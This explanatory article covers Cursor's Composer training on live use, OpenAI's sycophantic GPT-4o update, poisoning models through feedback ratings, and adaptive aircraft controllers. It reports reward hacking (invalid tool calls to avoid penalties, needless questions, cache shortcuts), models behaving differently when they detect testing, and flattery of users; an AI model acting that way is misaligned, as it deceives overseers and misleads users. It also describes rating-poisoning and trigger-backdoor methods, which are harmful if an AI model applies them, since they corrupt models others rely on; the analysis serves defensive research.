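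CursorBench, one of the test suites, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long. Cursor has also developed tests of how the model handles instructions, interruptions and ambiguous requests, whether it writes good code, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question.

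These tests run in a close copy of the system that customers use. But Federico Cassano of Cursor, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, said that the model can sometimes tell whether an environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. A checkpoint might therefore pass the tests and behave worse with customers.

Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give two versions of a model to separate groups of users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

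| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

They don't give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. The shorter waiting time may also explain some of the fall in dissatisfaction. If one conversation in ten previously led to a complaint, a standard test would need about 140,000 conversations in each group to detect a 3.13 per cent fall reliably. A popular coding tool can collect that many, so live tests suit small changes in common reactions. They are much less useful for faults that are rare or that users don't notice.

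### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. In the first, Composer exploited a data-cleaning rule. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and Cursor originally discarded records with invalid tool calls. Because Composer writes its own tool calls, its behaviour determined which records Cursor discarded. On tasks where it was likely to fail, it learned to make invalid calls and so avoid a negative reward.

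This can happen without any reward for broken calls. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt 95 per cent of the time and a broken call 5 per cent. Most of the valid attempts fail, and each failure makes further valid attempts less likely. Because the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent, broken calls become more common. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these records and counting the broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

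In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, and Composer could avoid that by not writing the code. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stop the decline.

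To see how such a fault works, suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a chance *p* of being good earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model asks a question whenever *p* is below 50 per cent. If users would rather have an attempt whenever *p* is above 30 per cent, the model asks too often. Giving each question a reward of −0.4 would move the threshold to 30 per cent, but it would also discourage necessary questions. Tab's reward has a similar threshold, but Cursor chose that one on purpose.

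Simulated training produced similar problems. While training Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team saw the model start writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line for everything instead of its other tools. The team watches for these habits during training and occasionally adds rewards to correct them.

### Which faults users expose

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit weaknesses at any step from collecting data to calculating the reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to hide. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while real users react badly when their work isn't done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, then raising it leads to a better model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw in the training system.

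That argument depends on its first condition. A fault lowers the reward only if users notice it in time and the software counts their reaction. The first and last rows of the table are invented examples, and the middle two are the faults Cursor reported.

| Fault | Would users notice within an hour? | Would the reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Usually | Yes |
| Broken tool call on a hard task | Probably, if the task fails | Not while Cursor discarded the record |
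| Needless clarifying question | Usually | Not under the original reward |
| Code that exposes a customer database | Rarely | Not if the user keeps the code |

Users could see both faults that Cursor reported, but the reward did not count them properly until engineers changed it. The exposed database is more worrying because the reward may even rise. If the code does what the user asked, the user keeps it, and Cursor records an edit that stayed in the codebase.

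Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, until hundreds of checkpoints later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help more with features that don't work than with flaws users aren't looking for. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss malicious feedback.

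Cheating in simulated training can be detected without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a working program and was rewarded based on automated tests. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checker cache and used it to recover a deleted function's signature (its inputs and output). In another, it reconstructed part of an outside software package from compiled Java code. Monitoring tools revealed both shortcuts. The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported this as a warning that the new model was more susceptible to reward hacking, but Cursor's post says only that large-scale training on artificial tasks can cause reward hacking.

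### What a five-hour gate can detect

If users don't notice a fault, Cursor has to find it through monitoring or through tests before release. How many test cases this takes depends on how rare the fault is. If it occurs in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases show no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

which is where the 3/*n* rule comes from. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 graded cases without a failure, and they need them for every checkpoint. Smaller tests will usually miss it.

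| Test cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

At the request volume reported for Tab in 2025, a fault affecting 1 in 10,000 requests would occur about 3,300 times in one two-hour cycle.

The rule suits faults that should almost never occur, such as deleting a user's files, but not ordinary mistakes. Composer 2 scored only 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, so failures are normal and testers have to compare average scores. If two equally good checkpoints each attempted a different random set of 1,000 tasks, their scores could easily differ by four percentage points by chance. Testing both on the same tasks reduces this noise, and so does repeating each task, as Cursor does. Still, a checkpoint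 slightly worse than the last can pass, and such losses may add up.

Cursor could probably run 30,000 cases within a cycle. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes clusters that can each start more than 500 isolated virtual machines a second, so one cluster could start all 30,000 in about a minute. Running the model on so many tasks at once would also take a lot of computing power, but a company that serves millions of requests has a lot of it.

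Grading the results is harder, because at ten minutes per case, people would need 5,000 hours for each checkpoint. Software can check whether a file still exists, but it can't reliably tell whether new code has a subtle security flaw. If an automatic grader catches only half of the faults, the test needs 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. Even with 30,000 cases, a grader that wrongly reports a fault in one of every 1,000 good cases would produce about 30 false reports per checkpoint, and one person checking them at ten minutes each would need the entire five hours.

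Fixed test cases also go out of date, as they did for the bank. Cursor could draw new ones from recent sessions, but someone would have to work out how to grade them.

Test results from an earlier checkpoint are useful evidence about a new one, but they don't give the 95 per cent guarantee. Successive checkpoints can be very similar. The Cursor Research Team reports that the weight changes in each step of Composer 2's training were small enough to compress to a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion weights. But small changes in weights can still reverse a decision. For example, Tab stops making a suggestion if its estimate of the chance of acceptance falls from 26 to 24 per cent.

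### A GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had far more time to test its GPT-4o update of April 2025 and still released a faulty model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model.

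The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with newer data and changes to memory. The resulting model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

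In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account three days later, it said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the effect.

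Two changes can pass separate tests but fail together. As an invented example, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and the user ratings. A candid answer gets a main reward 0.30 higher than a flattering one, but a user rating 0.40 lower.

| Change to the training | Weight of user ratings | Candid answer's lead on the main reward | Weighted lead of candid answer | Weighted lead of flattering answer |
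|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.040 |
| Ratings count for more | 30% | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Main reward separates the answers less | 10% | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.040 |
| Both | 30% | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.120 |

The model learns to flatter only when the two changes are combined. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, so a team that tested the changes separately would approve both.

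OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that repeated the training without the ratings. The ratings are therefore a plausible cause of the problem, but OpenAI has not measured how much they contributed. OpenAI also saw stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so in general.

### Why the update passed its tests

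Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide.

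OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

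The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Cursor faces the same problem if it trains Composer on users' reactions and then judges the model by similar reactions. A gate should use at least some evidence that was not part of the reward.

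The staff testers provided such evidence, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for their testing. However, OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they doubted every update, letting them block a release would have stopped the good ones too.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could clearly see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. On Monday OpenAI began returning to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems, and it ended about five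 days after the release began.

In those five days, a five-hour loop could have produced 24 checkpoints. OpenAI knew which version to restore because a single release had introduced the fault. If each checkpoint had been slightly more flattering than the last, A/B tests between neighbouring versions might have shown almost no difference, and engineers would have had to work out how far back to roll the model.

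Once Cursor's engineers understand a fault, the fast loop does let them correct the reward and release a retrained checkpoint the same day. This helps most when the fault shows up in something the company already measures, as the falling number of edits did.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality, even when the only evidence is people's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its other tests. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, OpenAI had already promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

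Most of these measures would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. Automated sycophancy tests could run on every checkpoint, but volunteers and staff testers need days. A reward based on whether people are still satisfied after a month would also come too late to train that day's checkpoints. OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small", whereas Cursor's method relies on several launches a day.

### Which developers retrain on live use

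Frequent retraining on live use still seems rare among developers of large language models, although it has long been normal in advertising. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. He had an interest in making Cursor look unusual, but researchers outside the company described a similar situation. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that models learn nothing from their users after release, and proposes a method that extracts lessons from records of a model's use, trains the model on them and releases the improved model to collect new records. The method is designed to work without a reward, because real use mostly produces text, such as error messages, instead of scores.

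Other makers of coding tools use data from their users but still publish separate, named releases. InfoQ (2025) reported that Windsurf trained its SWE-1 models on interactions in its own editor and evaluated them with benchmarks and blind experiments in production. Cognition released a preview of a later model, SWE-1.6, about a month before the general release. For SWE-check, a bug-finding agent, Cognition adjusted the reward to match how its own staff behaved when they tried early versions. Testing on staff provides real reactions without exposing customers to each new checkpoint, but staff at an AI company may not react like other programmers.

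In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.2. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a retailer's website, interprets this as a sign that xAI had introduced continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. Weekly releases could just as well come from ordinary training on prepared data, so the promise alone is weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether Cursor still runs its five-hour loop. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed its product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Earlier that month, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok in its models menu and used Grok 4.7 in most of its demonstrations. Cursor trained that model jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. It was released under its own version number after a longer period of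 reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours.

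## Poisoning a language model through its feedback button

The flattery in GPT-4o probably came in part from people who rated its answers sincerely. A user can also rate dishonestly, as spammers did when they reported spam to Gmail as "not spam". *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a user could change a language model. The attacker has an ordinary account, chooses the prompts and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but cannot write the answers. Earlier studies mostly assumed more access. For example, the attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) could insert finished pairs of answers into a training dataset.

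### Why an answer the model gives half the time shifts most

Preference training adjusts a model so that it gives more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. Hillel and colleagues mostly used a method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training started:

*r* = log (probability of the answer now / probability under the reference model)

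The loss for one rating is

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*))

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *z* measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall, and *β* sets how soon the loss levels off as *r* changes. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To lower the loss, training raises *r* for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for the others.

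Suppose the model chooses between a true answer and a false one, and gives the false one with probability *p*. A thumbs-up for the false answer shifts the odds in its favour by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. But the attacker can only give that thumbs-up when the false answer appears, which happens in a share *p* of attempts. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to

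*p* × (1 − *p*)

| How often the model gives the false answer | Average shift per attempt (relative units) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

The attacker does best with prompts that make the model give the false answer about half the time. Hillel and colleagues describe these as prompts for which *r* starts near zero. But if the reference is the starting checkpoint, *r* starts at zero for every answer, so the advantage must come from *p*(1 − *p*).

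Such prompts were easy to write. The two models in the training experiments gave the false answer in 47 and 68 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5, which the researchers didn't train, did so in 43 per cent. The attack then relies on generalisation. The same weights produce the answers to the attacker's odd prompt and to another user's plain question on the same subject, so a change in one can carry over to the other.

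### What 200 dishonest ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated a product's feedback logs with 2,000 training examples. Ten per cent were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The attacker tried to plant three kinds of content: facts about invented animals, false financial news, and computer code with a security flaw. The code turned off the check that a program is connected to the right server, which lets someone on the network intercept the data.

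Hillel and colleagues first tested how much preference training could teach at best. They put the false statements directly into the training data as preferred answers, which requires privileged access that an ordinary user does not have. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of open answers.

With only prompts and ratings, the results were weaker and much less even.

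| Target | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Model returned to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Model returned to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions had the flaw |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore shows that the model stopped favouring the true answer, but not that it came to favour the false one. The 65 per cent figure, from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence, is better evidence that it did.

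Multiple-choice tests also make an attack look more effective than it would be in normal use. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, while the true sentence has a probability of one in a hundred thousand. The model will choose the false sentence when those are the only two options, but it will almost always write something else when asked an open question.

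For invented animals and financial news, even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 did not change the open answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16 per cent of open answers contained the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues expect that more feedback would close the gap, but they are extrapolating from one run.

The code attack needed only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than replacing its knowledge with a new claim. At one rating a minute, 200 ratings take a little over three hours. The 5,000 ratings for the invented claims would take 83 hours, and the attack would still mostly fail. Insecure code is therefore the most realistic threat of the three targets, and coding assistants have also retrained on live use more often than other language models.

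The researchers repeated the invented-animal attack with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They call the effect comparable, but report poisoned answers only about 11 per cent of the time in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. The training method seems to matter more than they suggest.

### Why an ordinary release gate would pass the model

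Hillel and colleagues measured general ability with TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many school and university subjects. In the privileged experiment, where the attack worked best, the score fell from 63.2 per cent before training to 62.9 per cent after. In the financial news experiment, it rose by about two points. A gate like Cursor's, which checks for significant declines, would pass these models.

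General tests miss the attack because it changes answers on only one narrow subject. A test of history, law and physics contains no question about an animal the attacker invented. Adding ten thousand more questions of the same kind makes the average score more precise but still doesn't cover the attacker's subject. A live A/B test has the same weakness, since most users never ask about that subject.

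Baumgärtner and colleagues found the same pattern in the reward models that score answers during training. On one dataset, poisoned and clean reward models both agreed with ordinary human preferences 71.8 per cent of the time, but the poisoned ones strongly favoured answers that mentioned the attacker's chosen company or group.

An attacker with more control can also tie the bad behaviour to a trigger, a phrase or condition that ordinary tests don't contain. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that a model became unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. Its helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for the two poisoned years. The score was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which did not appear in the poisoned data. A developer who tested such a model only with earlier dates would have missed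 the problem.

### Ten per cent of the data, or 200 ratings

One objection to *LLM Hypnosis* is that no single user supplies 10 per cent of the feedback in a large product. If a company trains on a million ratings, 10 per cent would be 100,000, and the attacker's 200 would be 0.02 per cent.

Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data, citing *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase,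 then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. This suggests that the share of poisoned text did not decide the outcome, because otherwise the attack should have become much weaker as the models grew.

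The pattern also held in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example answers. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still mainly determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test preference training.

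Hillel and colleagues tested dilution using the financial news. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they mixed the poisoned examples with up to 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 per cent before the attack. This partly answers the objection about dilution, because the attack had an effect even when only about 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned. But a product with a million ratings would dilute the same 100 examples a hundred times further, and the test used multiple-choice questions on a subject where the model was already often wrong.

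### Why the pretraining result may not carry over

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to reproduce. In preference training, the loss instead depends on how an answer's probability compares with its probability under the reference model or with the probability of a rejected answer. The model can therefore learn to prefer the attacker's answer without becoming likely to write it.

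*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found this gap in two models trained with DPO. In the training data, 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned to make the models speak badly of AI when a trigger appeared. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, one gave the answer the attacker wanted 30 per cent of the time and the other 7 per cent. This attacker could write the answers, so a user with only a feedback button would probably do worse. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the attack through ratings alone yet.

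Pretraining attacks also use a trigger that almost never occurs in clean text, so clean documents don't teach the model anything different about it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that dilution had little effect because their clean examples pushed the model in unrelated directions, while all the poisoned ones pushed it the same way. That makes sense for an invented animal, which no honest user asks about. But if 5,000 people honestly rate answers about the stock market, many of their ratings push against the attacker's. The attack's success may then depend on the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject, much as an attacker's share of the traffic limited how far Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector could move. On an obscure subject, few honest ratings would oppose the attacker's, but fewer people would see the false answer.

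A mathematical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), also gives some reason for doubt. It shows that an attacker who adds records to a fixed preference dataset may need to add many.

Fu and colleagues' results can look like evidence that the share is what counts. They poisoned between 0.01 and 5 per cent of a preference dataset and counted how often the models mentioned a chosen name. For one model and the name "Tesla", they fitted

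log(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

By this formula, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06 per cent of answers when none of the data is poisoned, 0.07 per cent when 0.1 per cent is poisoned, 0.25 per cent when 1 per cent is poisoned and 4.5 per cent when 3 per cent is poisoned. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but their formula predicts almost no effect at the smallest shares. The formula also can't be used to tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

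It is also unclear how long a successful attack would last. Hillel and colleagues call the changes persistent, but their tests show only that the changes outlast the attacker's conversation. A product that keeps learning would also train on other people's later ratings, which might weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a trigger they had installed, and that their pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning. But an attacker with an account can keep adding new ratings.

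### Limits on each account

An operator can cap how many ratings from one account enter the training data, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. With a cap of five, an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, 40 accounts are enough whether the product has ten thousand users or a hundred million.

The cap also has to cover a long enough period. In a product that retrains every five hours, a limit of five ratings per training run would let one account supply 200 ratings in a little over eight days.

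Strict caps discard honest feedback from people who rate many answers. In a language with few speakers, a handful of users may provide most of the ratings. If a translator carefully rated 300 answers in that language, a cap of five would discard 295 of those ratings, while hardly affecting the feedback on English answers.

### Agreement across users

The operator could instead train only on judgements that many separate users share. This would stop a lone attacker who promotes an invented animal, because nobody else would confirm that it exists.

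Suppose 1,000 people ask about the dose of a common painkiller. The answer suits 970 of them, who give it a thumbs-up. The other 30 have kidney disease, know that the dose is dangerous for them, and give it a thumbs-down. A rule that keeps only ratings shared by at least 90 per cent of users would discard these patients' warnings. The operator cannot use the ratings alone to distinguish the patients from 30 accounts run by a rival drug company. Comparing ratings only within groups of similar users would protect the patients' view, but an attacker can take over a small group more easily.

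Some training methods make a similar assumption by treating a certain share of ratings as mistakes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack* lists systematic differences between raters as a source of noise in preference data, so a method that corrects for noise may also reduce the influence of people who honestly disagree.

Resistance to random mistakes also does not guarantee resistance to an attacker. *SAFER* (2025) reports that reversing up to 5 per cent of preference labels at random barely changed a reward model, while reversing carefully chosen labels substantially reduced its safety score and left its general chat score intact. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO designed for noisy labels and found an average attack success of 28.6, against 30.0 for ordinary DPO. Another method, IPO, lowered this to 22.7, but models trained with it on poisoned data also behaved less normally when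 no trigger was present. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a method for handling deliberate reversals up to a limit set in advance, so the operator still has to guess how many ratings are dishonest.

### Filtering odd prompts

The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* look strange, and a filter could learn to recognise them, but Hillel and colleagues got similar results with several different wordings, so filtering for one phrase would not be enough. A broader rule could exclude ratings on answers that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt. This would catch many invented facts, because the prompt has to supply them, but not insecure code that the model already knows how to write. It would also exclude ratings from people who paste in their own writing for correction.

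A filter is less useful the more honest records it removes for each poisoned one. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) measured this trade-off for text-to-image models. Its best detector caught 6.4 per cent of the poisoned pairs when set to remove 1 per cent of the clean ones, and 23.8 per cent when set to remove 5 per cent. The table applies these rates to a million honest ratings and 200 poisoned ones.

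| Share of honest ratings removed | Honest ratings lost | Poisoned ratings caught | Poisoned ratings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 13 | 187 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 48 | 152 |

A filter for strange text prompts could do much better than this, because that attacker had made the poisoned images hard to detect. But a filter trained on typical prompts would also remove honest feedback, most often from people whose prompts are unusual because they write in dialect, mix two languages, play word games or ask about rare problems.

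### Tests aimed at the attack, and trusted ratings

A successful attack is easy to find once testers try the relevant kind of coding task. If 60 per cent of a model's solutions contain the flaw, five such tasks have a 99 per cent chance of revealing it, and software can search for a disabled security check in seconds. A coding company could run these tests on every checkpoint, even in a five-hour cycle.

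False facts are harder to detect because nobody can list every claim an attacker might invent. The operator could group each batch of ratings by subject, then ask the old and new checkpoints plain questions about the subjects with the most unusual activity. Software can report which answers have changed, but a person has to find out which answer is right, because an honest correction produces the same signal as an attack. If speakers of a minority language teach the model the proper name of their town, for example, the reviewer may never have heard of the place and may reject the correction.

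Another approach is to check the ratings against a source that outsiders can't influence. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. In their experiments, a clean reward model rarely selected poisoned answers until most of the available answers were poisoned. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of clean ratings to correct a large, noisy set. In its published examples, models trained this way refused harmful requests that models trained with other reward models did not. These methods give more influence to the people who supply the trusted ratings. If none of them has kidney disease or speaks the minority language, the correction may remove feedback that they could not have provided.

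An operator can also give ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in production, reports that predicted thumbs-up ratings were too easy to exploit as a direct reward. They are now only one of several scores used to rank candidate answers, and the model trains on the best-ranked ones. This should weaken an attack, but a poisoned ranking can still influence the model. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their models by the same kind of selection, and after three rounds some of the models mentioned the attacker's target favourably in at least 95 per cent of their top-ranked answers. They estimate that an attacker who can corrupt only the ranking will probably fail unless the clean model already mentions the target in more than about 5 per cent of its answers, because a ranking can only select from what the model writes.

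## Aircraft that learn in flight, and why regulators prefer frozen models

Cursor's five-hour cycle gives engineers little time to test a new checkpoint. They have no time to test the changes a flight controller makes to itself in the air, because each change affects the aircraft's motion within a fraction of a second. Engineers have flown self-adjusting controllers since the late 1950s, and one such controller contributed to a fatal accident in 1967.

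### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew as high as 108 kilometres. Moving its tail surfaces turned it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect near space. A controller that steadies such an aircraft therefore needs different gains at different heights, where the gain is how far the controller moves a surface in response to a given rate of rotation. The pilot could select the gains on two of the three X-15s, while the third had a controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically.

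NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 adjusted its gain. The controller raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. As the aircraft fell back into thicker air, the oscillation grew and the controller lowered the gain. The designers didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

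This was adaptive control, not machine learning in today's sense. The MH-96 had no training data and adjusted one gain for each of three axes by a fixed rule. But it relied on a substitute signal, as a coding assistant does when it trains on accepted suggestions. The small oscillation indicated the right gain only while the controller could detect it. A large or sudden command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The gain then rose too far, and the aircraft's controls began a self-sustaining oscillation. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so a violent pitch oscillation could leave the pilot without roll control.

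On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what happened in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, sparks from the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted sideways, went into a spin, and came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died.

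Barshi and his co-authors list the MH-96 controller as a contributing factor, not the original cause. They blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and both the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger. However, the controller's oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off, which the evidence suggests he forgot to do when he took manual control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

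Adaptation can also hide faults. NASA found that pilots rarely noticed when an electronic component failed in flight, partly because the MH-96 compensated by adjusting the gain. The system also cancelled the small changes in balance that normally tell a pilot that the landing gear has moved. Pilots liked the lighter workload but felt uneasy without these cues.

### What a neural network adjusted on NASA's F-15

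In 2006 NASA let neural networks learn during flight on a modified F-15 fighter. They were meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a conventional controller that compared the aircraft's response with a mathematical model of how an aircraft should respond to the stick. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw (turning left or right), added corrections to the controller's commands. The pitch network had only seven weights, one of which set how strongly a rolling motion affected the pitch command.

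The software updated the weights 80 times a second by a rule of this form:

change in weight = −*G* × (error × input + *L* × |error| × weight)

Here the error measures how far the response was from the ideal one, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls each weight back towards zero so that the weights don't grow without limit. The network didn't need the damage to be diagnosed, because it reacted only to the error.

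NASA put several safeguards around the network. The weights had fixed limits, and a dead zone stopped the network from learning from small errors. Engineers set the dead zone's threshold 20 per cent above the largest errors they saw while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. Safety monitors ran on a separate flight-critical processor.

To simulate damage, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll more than it pitched. Two pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft and rated how easy this was, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The table shows their ratings for precise tracking.

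| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frozen | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

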